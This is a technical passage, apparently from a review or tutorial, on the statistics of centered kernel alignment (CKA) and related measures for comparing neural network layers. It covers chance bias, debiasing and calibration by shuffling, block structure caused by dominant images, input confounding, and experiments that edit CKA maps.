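The researcher chooses the number of neighbours, k, and can keep it fixed, whereas the participation ratio differs between models and between layers. Comparing the neighbour overlap of two small models with that of two large models is therefore fair in this respect, but comparing their standard CKA may not be.

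Gröger and colleagues found that Procrustes scores, like CKA scores, have a baseline that depends on width. The average correlation in CCA is most inflated when the width is close to the number of inputs. RSA scores stay near zero for unrelated data because a correlation first subtracts the average from each table of dissimilarities.

### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonals cause most of the trouble, debiased CKA sets them to zero. It replaces each HSIC in the CKA formula with the unbiased estimate by Le Song and colleagues,

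HSIC = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((m − 1)(m − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1/(m − 2) ] / (m(m − 3)),

where K̃ and L̃ are the uncentered Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal and 1 is a column of ones. The first term adds up products over pairs of different inputs, and the other two take care of the centering.

Shi and colleagues prove that debiased CKA averages exactly zero over all shuffles if each network's estimated HSIC with itself is positive. Individual chance scores can be negative, and their typical magnitude is about √2/m, which is 0.007 with 201 inputs and 0.0014 with 1,001. A debiased CKA of 0.02 on 1,001 inputs would be far outside the range of chance but still a very small similarity.

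Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the correction for comparisons with brain data, which often have far more measurements per image than images. They first compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 features. Standard CKA rose steadily with the number of features, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. According to an approximation they quote, standard CKA is 0.07 for the narrowest matrix and 0.71 for the widest. It would approach 1 only if both matrices were very wide.

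They then compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings of people looking at photos. The recordings used fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and MEG, which detects magnetic fields, with three people for each method. Standard CKA increased from earlier to later layers in both networks, even after they shuffled the brain responses so that the responses no longer matched the photos. For MEG, shuffling made no difference. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. For the unshuffled data, it was slightly positive for fMRI and still showed no similarity for MEG. Without the shuffled control, the rise in standard CKA would have looked like evidence that later layers resemble the brain more.

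### When the neurons are a sample too

Debiased CKA corrects for having only some of the possible inputs. Neuroscientists also record only some of the neurons in a brain region, and Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low on average. The denominator of CKA compares each population with itself, so each recorded neuron meets itself there, which inflates the denominator. The numerator compares neurons from different populations and has no such problem. The result is approximately

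debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √( (1 + (γ_A − 1)/Q_A) · (1 + (γ_B − 1)/Q_B) ),

where Q is the number of recorded neurons and γ is the participation ratio of the full population with unlimited inputs. The approximation assumes that the neurons are a random sample, that they all have the same variance, and that the HSIC estimates fluctuate little. If two populations represent the inputs identically with a participation ratio of 100, recording 50 neurons from each gives a score of 0.34 instead of 1.

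Chun and colleagues therefore also leave out every term that pairs a neuron with itself. They tested this on artificial populations with a true CKA of 1. For 200 neurons and 300-dimensional inputs, their formula predicts a debiased CKA of 0.40, whereas the new estimate stayed close to 1 even with far fewer neurons.

They also used electrode recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques. When they split the electrodes in one region of one animal into two groups, the true CKA between the groups should have been 1 on average. Debiased CKA was much lower and depended on the number of electrodes, while the new estimate was close to 1. Between the two animals, the new estimate was about 0.6 for V1 (an early visual area), 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT (a late one). Image networks matched IT less well than V1, but relative to how well the two animals matched each other, they did about equally well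 in all three areas.

Murphy and colleagues concluded from their random matrices that debiased CKA doesn't depend on the number of features. Chun and colleagues object that this holds only if the true CKA is zero, because the error multiplies the true score and so has no effect when that score is zero.

The neuron correction is often unnecessary for artificial networks, because researchers can record every neuron in a layer. Debiased CKA then already estimates how similar two such layers would be with unlimited inputs. The correction by Chun and colleagues instead estimates the similarity of larger populations from which those neurons might have come. In a test by Gröger and colleagues on artificial data with a shared signal, the neuron-corrected score stayed near its maximum, far above debiased CKA. On unrelated data, the corrected score varied widely around zero.

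### A distance with an unbiased estimate

Even this correction leaves a small bias, because CKA is a ratio and dividing one unbiased estimate by another doesn't generally give an unbiased result. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased in all cases when the neurons are a sample.

Their counterexample uses two response patterns, φ₁ and φ₂, that are uncorrelated over the inputs. Every neuron in the first population has pattern φ₁, while each neuron in the second has φ₁ with probability p and φ₂ otherwise. The true CKA is p/√(2p² − 2p + 1). A researcher who samples N neurons from the second population learns about p only from how many of them have φ₁. The average value of any estimator is therefore a sum of terms like pʲ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ with constant coefficients, which is a polynomial in p. The true CKA is not a polynomial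 in p, so no estimator of it is unbiased over any range of p. The same argument rules out an unbiased estimator of the squared Procrustes distance, which is 2 − 2√p in this example.

Xiong and colleagues propose using the Centered Kernel Distance (CKD) when data are scarce. It combines the same three ingredients as CKA without dividing:

CKD² = HSIC(A, A) + HSIC(B, B) − 2 · HSIC(A, B).

Each Gram matrix is first divided by the number of neurons. Each term in CKD² has an unbiased estimate, so the sum of these estimates is an unbiased estimate of CKD².

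They also bound how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. For M inputs and N_A and N_B neurons, let ε = 1/M + 1/N_A + 1/N_B. The variance is then less than

C · (CKD² · ε + ε²),

where C depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can get. The bound assumes that inputs and neurons are independent random samples and that the fourth moments of the responses are finite. It gets tighter as the two representations become more alike. The rate doesn't depend on the dimension of the input space, so natural images don't need vastly more samples than simple stimuli. Xiong and colleagues didn't try to find the smallest possible C, and they recommend calculating error bars by resampling both inputs and neurons. When the distance is close to zero, this resampling becomes unreliable and they suggest a permutation test.

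The predicted rate held in random one-layer networks, in image networks trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labeled photos) and in the macaque recordings. Because ε is the sum of the three fractions, 10,000 images can't make up for only 50 neurons. Xiong and colleagues advise using roughly equal numbers of inputs and neurons. In the same experiments, the variance of CKA depended much less regularly on these two numbers.

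Repeated recordings also add noise. If the noise is independent across neurons, the CKD² estimate remains unbiased with one presentation of each image. Correlated noise biases the estimate, even with more images or neurons, but Xiong and colleagues give a version of the estimator that removes this bias using two presentations of each image.

The drawback of dropping the division is that CKD, like HSIC, depends on the scale of the activations and has no fixed maximum. Xiong and colleagues claim only that CKD is easier to estimate, not that it is a better measure of similarity in general.

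### Reporting the best of many layer pairs

Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Even if all the scores arose by chance, the highest would be above a typical one. This effect tends to be larger for deeper models because they have more pairs of layers to compare.

Gröger and colleagues bound this effect for M layer pairs. Suppose the chance scores of all pairs vary around the same mean μ, and the probability that a given score exceeds μ by t or more is at most exp(−t²/2σ²). The probability that at least one of the M scores does so is then at most M · exp(−t²/2σ²). This bound drops below 1 when t reaches σ√(2 log M) and shrinks rapidly after that. It follows that

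average highest score ≤ μ + 3σ√(log M).

The layers don't have to be independent for this to hold, which is useful because neighbouring layers of a network usually resemble each other.

The factor √(log M) grows slowly with the number of layer pairs, M. It is 2.2 for two models with 12 layers each (144 pairs) and 2.8 for two models with 48 layers each (2,304 pairs). The effect of the search therefore depends mostly on σ. If the chance scores are roughly normally distributed, σ is about 0.0014 for debiased CKA on 1,001 inputs, and searching 2,304 pairs adds at most about 0.01 to the score.

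Standard CKA is more vulnerable because its baseline differs between layer pairs. If the participation ratios of two models' layers range from 10 to 300, the baselines on 1,001 inputs range from 0.01 to 0.3. A search for the highest score then favours layers with high participation ratios, whether or not they are similar.

### Calibrating by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any measure with a known maximum and takes the search into account. For a measure with a maximum of 1, it goes as follows:

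1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and note the highest.
2. Shuffle the inputs of the second model, using the same new order for all of its layers.
3. Recalculate the score for every pair of layers and note the new highest, whichever pair it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, for example 200.
5. Sort the K shuffled maxima together with the real one. The threshold τ is the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With α = 0.05 and K = 200, this is the 191st of 201 values.
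6. The calibrated score is (real maximum − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if that is negative.
7. The p-value is the number of shuffled maxima at least as high as the real one, plus one, divided by K + 1.

For a single pair of layers, the procedure is the same except that there is no search. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 with a threshold of 0.5, and 0.56 with a threshold of 0.1.

With α = 0.05, the calibrated score for two unrelated models is above zero at most 5% of the time. This guarantee requires every pairing of the inputs to be equally likely when the models are unrelated. It can fail when inputs come in groups, such as several sentences from the same article, and the researcher then has to shuffle in a way that preserves the groups. The procedure takes little compute for CKA because shuffling only rearranges Gram matrices that the researcher has already computed. Gröger and colleagues needed about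 20 milliseconds per layer pair for 200 shuffles on an older graphics card.

They tested it on artificial data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 neurons, drawn from normal distributions and from distributions with more extreme values. For unrelated data, raw CKA rose with the ratio of neurons to inputs, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. The false positive rate was at most 5%, and the procedure detected shared signals more often as they became stronger. When the researchers added increasing noise to a shared signal, raw scores were still around 0.4 to 0.6 after the signal had become undetectable, but calibrated scores fell to nearly zero. They recommend at least 200 shuffles because calibrated scores were erratic with fewer than 50.

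One test of the correction for searching across layers for the highest score used pairs of unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers and eight times as many neurons as inputs. The highest raw CKA increased with the number of layers. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score still left some inflation, but recalculating the maximum in every shuffle removed it. The layers were independent of one another, so the test probably exaggerates the effect of searching in real networks.

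Calibration can also recover the true amount of similarity. In the earlier example with a true CKA of 0.25, the raw score is about 0.625 and the baseline is 0.5, so the calibrated score is about (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated and debiased CKA agreed closely in their tests, in which both representations had the same width.

Debiased and calibrated CKA can differ when one representation has a much higher participation ratio than the other. For example, two representations might have participation ratios of 900 and 100 on 1,001 inputs, a baseline of 0.3, and a raw CKA of 0.45. If all activation vectors are about equally long, debiased CKA is roughly 0.5, but calibrated CKA is at most 0.21. The calibrated score is lower because calibration divides by the distance between the baseline and 1, even though two representations with such different participation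 ratios can't have a raw CKA close to 1.

Calibration can reverse the order of two scores. If a pair of small models has a raw score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, and a pair of large models has a raw score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.4, their calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.33. Shi and colleagues argue that calibration alone can cause such reversals, which matters in the dispute over whether larger models converge on the same representation. Xiong and colleagues add that finding the right zero point doesn't correct for sampling only some of the neurons.

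### Noise and sample size in training

Chance also affects what networks learn. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained identical networks on separate, noisy samples of data from the same source and compared their representations. They used a measure other than CKA, based on how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts which inputs are close to it in the other.

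For networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, they derive the similarity exactly under simplifying assumptions, including that the two sets of training data vary along the same directions. Let S be the ratio of signal to noise in the training data and α the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. The correlation between what the two networks learn is

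S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1, and αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1.

Cleaner data always make the networks more similar, but more data can make them less similar. With S = 10, the correlation falls from 0.53 at α = 0.7 to 0.09 at α = 1.01, then rises to 0.91 at α = 2. The correlation is lowest when the network has just enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly, including the noise. Umar and Laio observed the same pattern in nonlinear networks and on real classification data. They also found that networks that performed better on new data were not always more similar.

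A low similarity score between two different models could come from noisy or scarce training data rather than a difference in design. Comparing two training runs of the same model, each on a different sample of data, shows how much similarity to expect when the design is identical.

### What a score needs beside it

Suppose two studies each report a standard CKA of 0.6 between layers with participation ratios of 100. The first used 201 inputs, so its baseline is 0.5 and its debiased CKA is only about 0.2. The second used 10,001 inputs, so its baseline is 0.01 and its debiased CKA is still about 0.6. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the studies report the number of inputs and either the participation ratios or the average score after shuffling.

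A study should report which HSIC estimator it used and how many layer pairs it searched. If it reports the highest score, it should compare that score with the highest scores from shuffled inputs over the same pairs. It should report the size of the score even when it gives a p-value, because with thousands of inputs even a negligible similarity is statistically significant. Error bars from repeating the comparison on fresh samples of inputs show whether a difference between two scores is larger than the sampling error. The score between two training runs of the same model is a realistic upper reference point, and it is often well below 1.

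## Comparing the layers of a network

The best evidence for CKA comes from a test whose correct answer is known. If two networks have the same design and differ only in their random starting weights, the third layer of one should resemble the third layer of the other more than it resembles the other's second or fourth layer. A measure that can't match layers in this simple case is hard to trust when the correct answer is unknown.

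### Matching layers between training runs

Kornblith and colleagues ran this test on ten convolutional networks, which process a picture by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across it. Each network had ten layers and had learned to classify the photos in CIFAR-10. For each of the nine layers before the output, they found the most similar layer in every other network and counted how often it was the corresponding one. Guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

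The researchers repeated the test on ten transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which they had trained to translate English into German. They used 75,804 tokens as input. Guessing among the twelve sublayers would be right about 8% of the time. Each sublayer computes an update and then adds it to a running total, so they could record activations before or after the addition.

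| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers, before the addition | Transformers, after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| RBF-kernel CKA, σ = 0.4 of the median distance | 99.1% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 90.8% | 84.7% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 95.3% | 95.2% |

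On the convolutional networks, linear CKA made almost no mistakes, while the CCA variants did little better than guessing. On the transformers, every measure clearly did better than guessing, and CCA outperformed linear CKA at three of the four positions that Kornblith and colleagues tested.

The widths of the layers probably explain much of this difference. Each of the first two layers of the convolutional networks has 16,384 neurons (16 filters at each of 32 × 32 positions). Even 16,384 columns of random numbers could account for about a third of the variance of any pattern over the 50,000 images used in the comparison. CCA and regression are therefore biased towards wide layers, whatever those layers contain. This problem disappears in the transformers, where all layers are equally wide and the tokens far outnumber the neurons. The 99.3% is good evidence that CKA works on layers of very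 different widths, but not that it is the better measure everywhere.

Normalization also matters. HSIC, the numerator of CKA, matched only 22.2% of the layers in the convolutional networks, presumably because layers with large activations score highly against every layer.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, obtained the same result with another architecture. They trained five copies of ResNet-18, a common image network, and found that each layer in one copy was on average most similar under CKA to the corresponding layer in another.

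Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks of different depths, for which there is no known correct matching of layers. Judging by the CKA scores, a deeper network's extra layers fit between the layers of a shallower one, so a layer halfway through one resembles a layer about halfway through the other. The other measures did not match the layers in any sensible order.

The matching test depends only on which layer scores highest. A measure would pass if corresponding layers scored 0.31 and their neighbours 0.30, so passing doesn't establish how to interpret a score of 0.8. Corresponding layers also have the same width, position and type of operation, and some of their similarity may come from this shared design rather than from learning.

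### Reading a CKA map

A CKA map is a colored grid in which the cell in row i and column j shows the CKA between layers i and j. If both axes show the same network, the map is symmetric and every cell on the diagonal is 1. If they show two networks, the diagonal contains the scores of corresponding layers. A bright square along the diagonal means several consecutive layers have similar representations. Color scales often differ between maps, even within one figure, so the same shade can stand for 0.5 in one map and 0.8 in another.

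Kornblith and colleagues used these maps to study what happens when a network has too many layers. They took a convolutional network that classified 94.1% of test photos correctly and repeated its layers. Doubling the depth raised accuracy to 95.0%, but accuracy fell to 93.2% at four times the original depth and to 91.9% at eight times. In the map of the deepest network, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. To check this, the researchers trained a probe on every layer. The probes became more accurate from layer to layer in the shallower networks, but in the deepest one they stopped improving less than halfway through the layers. Because the probes don't use CKA, their results are separate evidence that the later layers refine the representation very little, as the map had suggested.

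Other patterns come from the design of the network. Most deep networks now have residual connections, which means that a group of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it:

X₍ₗ₊₁₎ = X₍ₗ₎ + F₍ₗ₎,

where X₍ₗ₎ is the running total, often called the residual stream, and F₍ₗ₎ is the update. Kornblith and colleagues mapped a ResNet, a convolutional network of this kind, and found a fine grid pattern. Activations recorded just after an addition resembled those recorded after other additions, while activations from inside the groups of layers resembled neither these nor one another. Because the two kinds alternate, the map looks like a checkerboard. Plotting the two kinds separately removes the grid and shows a coarser pattern, in which layers that work at the same image resolution are more alike.

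Transformers also show a checkerboard pattern of similarity between sublayers. They alternate between attention sublayers and feed-forward sublayers, which process each token separately, and updates from sublayers of the same type resemble each other.

The residual stream also makes neighbouring layers look alike almost regardless of what they do. Suppose an update is uncorrelated with the stream, has a tenth of its variance, and spreads that variance over its components in the same proportions. Since XᵀF = 0, linear CKA between the stream before and after the update simplifies to

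CKA = ‖XᵀX‖ / ‖XᵀX + FᵀF‖.

The CKA score is 0.91 if the update uses the same directions as the stream and 0.995 if it uses entirely different ones. Most readers would take either score to mean that the layer did almost nothing, even though all the information in the update is new. Residual connections make a high score between neighbouring layers likely, so it is weak evidence that the layers refine the features only a little. Comparing the updates themselves, or deleting a layer and measuring the effect, gives better evidence of what the layer contributes.

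Such maps are hard to interpret without these checks, as a recent example shows. In *TGO-II*, Kapil and Upla (2026) trained a small vision transformer for 100 passes through the training data and tracked the CKA between its twelve layers on 1,000 fixed images, using the vector of the extra token that summarizes each image. The average over all pairs of layers dropped quickly at first and then levelled off. At the end of training, neighbouring layers were still very similar. The lowest of these scores was between layers 4 and 5, and scores were high from layer 6 onward. SVCCA showed the same pattern.

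Kapil and Upla conclude that layers specialize as training proceeds. The decline in CKA is consistent with that, but they didn't probe or delete any layers, and a simpler explanation is possible. Their earlier work found that the variance in such a network spreads over more directions during training. If all layers share a few dominant directions in the residual stream at the start, CKA begins high and falls as those directions become less dominant, whether or not the layers specialize. The residual stream could also explain the high scores among the later layers.

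### Blocks of similar layers in large networks

The most studied pattern in CKA maps is the block structure, a large bright square that covers much of the later part of the network. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) named it in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, for which they trained ResNets of many depths and widths. The block structure appeared in the maps of very deep or very wide networks, while the maps of small networks showed the usual checkerboard. It also appeared when they removed the residual connections, so those connections don't explain it.

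Storing every activation for the whole test set would take too much memory when comparing hundreds of layers, so the researchers fed in 256 images at a time. For each batch, they calculated unbiased estimates of the three HSIC terms in CKA. They then averaged each term over the batches and divided only at the end. They prove that each averaged term converges to its value for the full dataset. Averaging the batches' CKA scores would not generally give the full-dataset score, because averaging ratios is not equivalent to dividing the averaged terms. The method also removes the chance inflation that affects standard CKA, so the blocks are not an artifact of too few inputs.

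The block structure depends on the size of the network relative to its training data. When the researchers kept the design fixed and trained on smaller parts of CIFAR-10, blocks appeared in narrower networks that had shown none with the full dataset. The blocks were present in every training run, although their exact size and position varied.

Within a block, a single principal component accounts for most of the variance, and all the layers share it. CKA weights each pair of components by their variances, so the first pair outweighs the rest, and the CKA between two layers reduces to the squared correlation between their first components. Removing the first component from every layer made the block almost disappear.

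The researchers ran two further tests of whether the layers in a block are redundant. Linear probes improved steadily through networks without a block but hardly improved inside a block. The researchers then deleted groups of layers one at a time, starting from the end of each of the network's three stages and leaving the residual connections in place. Deleting groups from the middle stage barely affected accuracy in networks with a block but reduced it in networks without one. The block therefore coincided with layers that the network could do without, as in the over-deep network of Kornblith and colleagues. Unlike that network, these large networks were not worse than smaller ones. A 164-layer network reached 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.5% for a 32-layer one.

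Layers outside the blocks resembled the corresponding layers in other training runs, but the blocks in two runs of the same design were highly dissimilar. If the shared component captured something important about the photos, it should have appeared in different runs too.

Two years later, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, by the same three researchers (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022), explained the block structure. They measured how large the dominant component is in the network's representation of each test image. It is small for most images, but for a small group it is orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images are the same throughout a block and look alike. They all had blue backgrounds in one training run of a 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another. In networks trained on microscope images of tissue,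 they had plain pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

The researchers confirmed the cause in two ways. First, they calculated CKA without the dominant images. Removing the top 10% eliminated the block in all three runs they examined, and in one run removing the top 1% was enough. Second, they made plain images by filling the frame with the color of a photo's top left pixel. A blue image activated the "blue" network even more strongly than the photo it came from, while a white image had a much smaller effect. In the "white" network it was the other way round.

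So few images can dominate a map of CKA values because they can account for most of the variance. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images lie 30 times the typical vector length away from the others in each of two layers. The direction toward them then has about nine times as much variance as everything else combined. CKA between the two layers is about 0.99 or higher, even if the layers arrange the other 9,900 images in completely unrelated ways. This is the effect of shared outliers described earlier, and in these networks it arose in ordinary training. Blocks also appeared with RBF and cosine kernels, although they were particularly strong with linear CKA.

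The bright square therefore shows that all these layers separate a few images from the rest, but it doesn't show how they represent the other images. The probing and deletion results still stand, because they don't depend on CKA. Together, the two studies suggest that the layers in these networks no longer look nearly identical once the dominant images are removed, yet networks of this kind can lose some of those layers with little effect on performance. So a moderate or low CKA between two layers doesn't mean that the network needs both.

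Maps can also hide changes during training. In a 110-layer network trained for 300 epochs, some structure was visible after the first epoch, and the map changed little after the twentieth. But during the first half of training, the block's representations were still quite dissimilar to the final ones, and the set of dominant images kept shifting. Detecting these changes required comparing each intermediate version of the network directly with the final one, rather than comparing only their maps.

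Training choices affect whether a block forms. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty whenever a layer's first component accounted for more than 20% of the variance. This removed the block without reducing accuracy, and accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, and when training data were scarce. Randomly altering the colors of the training images and starting from a pretrained network each weakened the block. Nguyen and colleagues caution that such changes have other effects, so the small gains in accuracy may not come from removing the block.

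They left language models for later work. In those models, the very large activations at the first token of each text are a likely counterpart to the dominant images, and they may explain the near-identical middle layers that Yang and colleagues saw in two Qwen models. If so, an ablation (disabling a component to see what depends on it) like the one Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues performed on LLaMA3 8B should also make such a block of near-identical layers fade from a CKA map.

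### Early layers and the raw input

High scores in the first few layers have a different cause. Davari and colleagues compared three versions of a nine-layer convolutional network: one that had learned to classify CIFAR-10 photos, one that had memorized the same photos with random labels and so could not have learned anything useful about the classes, and one that was untrained. In the early layers, the first network had a fairly high CKA with both of the others, whether or not they shared its random starting weights.

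Despite the high CKA scores, the filters in the first two layers looked completely different in the three networks. Probes on these layers also differed in how accurately they classified photos, so Davari and colleagues concluded that high CKA doesn't imply equally useful features. They used the unbiased estimate of HSIC, so chance is not a good explanation for the high scores.

Kornblith and colleagues seem to report the opposite. They found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar early layers, and that similarity with untrained networks was "much lower". The two studies used different designs, and they may also disagree less than it appears, because a score can be high in absolute terms and still be well below that between two properly trained networks.

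Untrained layers can score highly because they largely preserve how similar their inputs are to one another. Let X₀ be the matrix of raw inputs, with one row of centered pixel values per image, and let a layer multiply it by a matrix W of independent random weights. The layer's output has the Gram matrix X₀WWᵀX₀ᵀ. With many neurons, WWᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the output's Gram matrix is close to a multiple of X₀X₀ᵀ, the Gram matrix of the raw images. Two such layers with unrelated weights therefore both have a CKA near 1 with the pixels and with each other. Convolutions and nonlinear functions weaken this effect but don't remove it, and it fades in deeper layers.

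Cui and colleagues treat the raw inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things look related. In one example, they compared the first layers of several ResNet-18 networks on 20 photos. Two networks whose weights they had scrambled with heavy noise had a CKA of 0.99. A network pretrained on ImageNet and the same network after further training on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95.

Their correction subtracts the part of each Gram matrix that the raw inputs can predict. Let K₀ be the Gram matrix of the raw inputs and K that of a layer. The corrected matrix is

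K − αK₀,

where α is the number that makes the entries of the result as small as possible in total squared size. The subtraction can leave negative eigenvalues, which a valid kernel can't have, so Cui and colleagues set these to zero and rescale the rest. They then calculate CKA from the corrected matrices as usual. In the example with 20 photos, this deconfounded CKA is 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the related pair, which is the order one would expect.

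The correction can reverse an order because it works like a partial correlation. Write r₁ and r₂ for the CKA of each layer with the raw inputs and r₁₂ for the CKA between the layers. Apart from the adjustment of the eigenvalues, the corrected score is

(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If two random layers each score 0.99 with the pixels and 0.985 with each other, their corrected score is 0.25. If two trained layers each score 0.9 with the pixels and 0.95 with each other, their corrected score is 0.74. The random layers' similarity to the pixels accounts for almost all of their similarity to each other, but the trained layers also share something that the pixels lack.

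Cui and colleagues also ran a larger test than the one with twenty photos, using the CIFAR-10 test set. They compared the ImageNet network with 50 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of these pairs each measure identified as significantly more similar than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by either adding strong noise to the weights or shuffling them. In the third of eight blocks of layers, standard CKA identified none of the trained pairs when compared with the noisy networks, and all of them when compared with the shuffled ones. In the fourth block, it identified 0% and 28%. Deconfounded CKA identified all of them in both blocks, with either type of random network. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4%. Either the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks differ in their later layers, since the two datasets contain different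 classes, or both measures fail to detect the similarities between them.

The correction also changed the result when Cui and colleagues compared layers of XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on many languages. They trained copies of the model to rate the similarity of sentences in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and expected the layers to change more for languages that a classifier could easily tell apart from English. Standard CKA between the original and retrained layers had a rank correlation of −0.36 with this measure of language similarity, while deconfounded CKA reached 0.92. However, they tested only four languages, and their expectation is debatable because the model had already been trained on all of them.

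Subtracting the input's influence isn't always appropriate. If two networks both preserve the arrangement of the raw images, that similarity is real, and a researcher interested in the geometry itself has no reason to discard it. The correction matters when someone takes the score as evidence of shared learning. The correction also assumes that the input similarities have a simple additive effect, which Cui and colleagues consider less plausible in deep layers. When they subtracted the previous layer's similarities instead, they identified more pairs in the deeper blocks, but this method discards what the earlier layers contributed. A simpler safeguard is to calculate the same map for untrained networks of the same design and look only at what training adds.

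### Editing the map

Davari and colleagues then asked how much a network's behaviour determines its map. They started with a convolutional network that classified 85.9% of CIFAR-10 test photos correctly, chose a target map, and trained the network further. One part of the training objective kept the network's outputs close to those of the original, and the other penalized the gap between the actual and target CKA for every pair of layers. The procedure reduced the weight on the second part when accuracy on held-out photos fell too far, and increased it otherwise.

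| Target map | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |

They also used drawings as targets, including a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin. The resulting maps closely resembled the drawings, and accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. Editing the maps also barely changed accuracy on photos with added blur, noise, fog and similar corruptions. The original network averaged 66.0% on these photos, and the three networks in the table with edited maps averaged between 65.5% and 66.0%.

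This shows that networks with almost the same accuracy can have very different maps. We therefore can't infer from a bright map alone that a network has redundant layers, or from a dark one that every layer does something different. The experiment is better read as showing that someone could forge a map, which matters mainly for models of unknown origin. It doesn't prove that ordinary training produces misleading maps, because these networks were trained explicitly to match a target map and ordinary networks aren't.

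The edited networks had also changed internally, so their maps were not false. Davari and colleagues took the network edited to make all layers as similar as possible and plotted its last hidden layer along the two largest principal components. Part of one class had moved far away from all the other photos. They had not specified how the optimizer should raise CKA, and it produced a small group of outliers, much like the dominant images in the large ResNets.

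They then edited the block structure by training 34-layer ResNets at two, four and five times the usual width with the narrow version's map as a target. The patterns typical of wide networks disappeared. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at double width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times the width, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. The edited maps still looked like the narrow network's map when the researchers recalculated them on microscope images of tissue, which were not in the training data. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that penalizing the first component removes the block without reducing accuracy.

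Some edits lowered accuracy more than others. In a vision transformer with eight blocks of layers and an accuracy of 88.7%, making all the blocks similar lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, but making them all dissimilar lowered it by 3.5. With an RBF kernel whose bandwidth was 0.4 of the median distance, making all layers of the convolutional network dissimilar lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The residual stream may explain the transformer result. Making successive blocks dissimilar requires overwriting information that would normally be passed along, whereas a few outliers are enough to make them look alike.

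## Relations among data points that CKA misses

Davari and colleagues changed a network's CKA map while its answers stayed almost the same. Conversely, CKA can stay close to 1 while every input's nearest neighbour changes.

Suppose network A places eight inputs in two clusters, at −10 and +10 on one axis. Each cluster contains four inputs, a, b, c and d, at −2, −1, 1 and 2 on the other axis. Network B has the same arrangement, but with b and c swapped in both clusters. The nearest neighbours are a with b and c with d in A, but a with c and b with d in B, so every input has a different nearest neighbour in the two networks.

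The swap barely changes CKA. XᵀX and YᵀY are both diagonal with entries 800 and 20, and YᵀX is diagonal with entries 800 and 12, so

CKA = (800² + 12²) / (800² + 20²) ≈ 0.9996.

The gap between the two clusters accounts for 98% of the variance and more than 99.9% of the weight in CKA. The score correctly reflects that both networks separate the same two groups. But for every input, a search tool that returned the closest match would return a different item with one network than with the other.

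### Which relations determine which

A representation sets up many relations among its inputs, and Shi and colleagues order them by strength. One relation determines another if we can work out the second from the first alone. From weak to strong, the main ones are:

1. Nearest neighbours: which k inputs lie closest to each input. Neighbour overlap depends only on this.
2. Rankings: the order of all other inputs by their distance from each input.
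3. The order of all distances, including distances between pairs that have no input in common. RSA with a rank correlation depends on this.
4. Distances up to scale: every distance, apart from one common factor. Linear CKA depends on this, because a centered Gram matrix is −½ times the centered table of squared distances.

Each relation determines all those before it, provided that no two distances are equal. If we know every distance up to scale, we can sort them. The sorted list contains the ranking from each input, and the first k entries of that ranking are the input's k nearest neighbours.

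None of these steps works in reverse. If an input's two nearest neighbours trade places, the set of two stays the same but the ranking changes. To show that rankings don't determine the order of all distances, Shi and colleagues use four points that almost form a rectangle: (0, 0), (2.1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1). Moving the second point to (1.9, 0) leaves the ranking from every point unchanged. But the bottom edge, which was longer than the top edge, is now shorter. No single point's ranking compares these two edges, because they share no endpoint.

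The ordering applies to exact agreement. If CKA is exactly 1, two representations have the same distances up to scale, and therefore the same rankings and neighbours. But as the two clusters show, a CKA of 0.9996 guarantees nothing about nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues similarly note that two representations can come very close on a strong relation and still fail a strict test on a weak one, because a tiny change can reverse a near tie.

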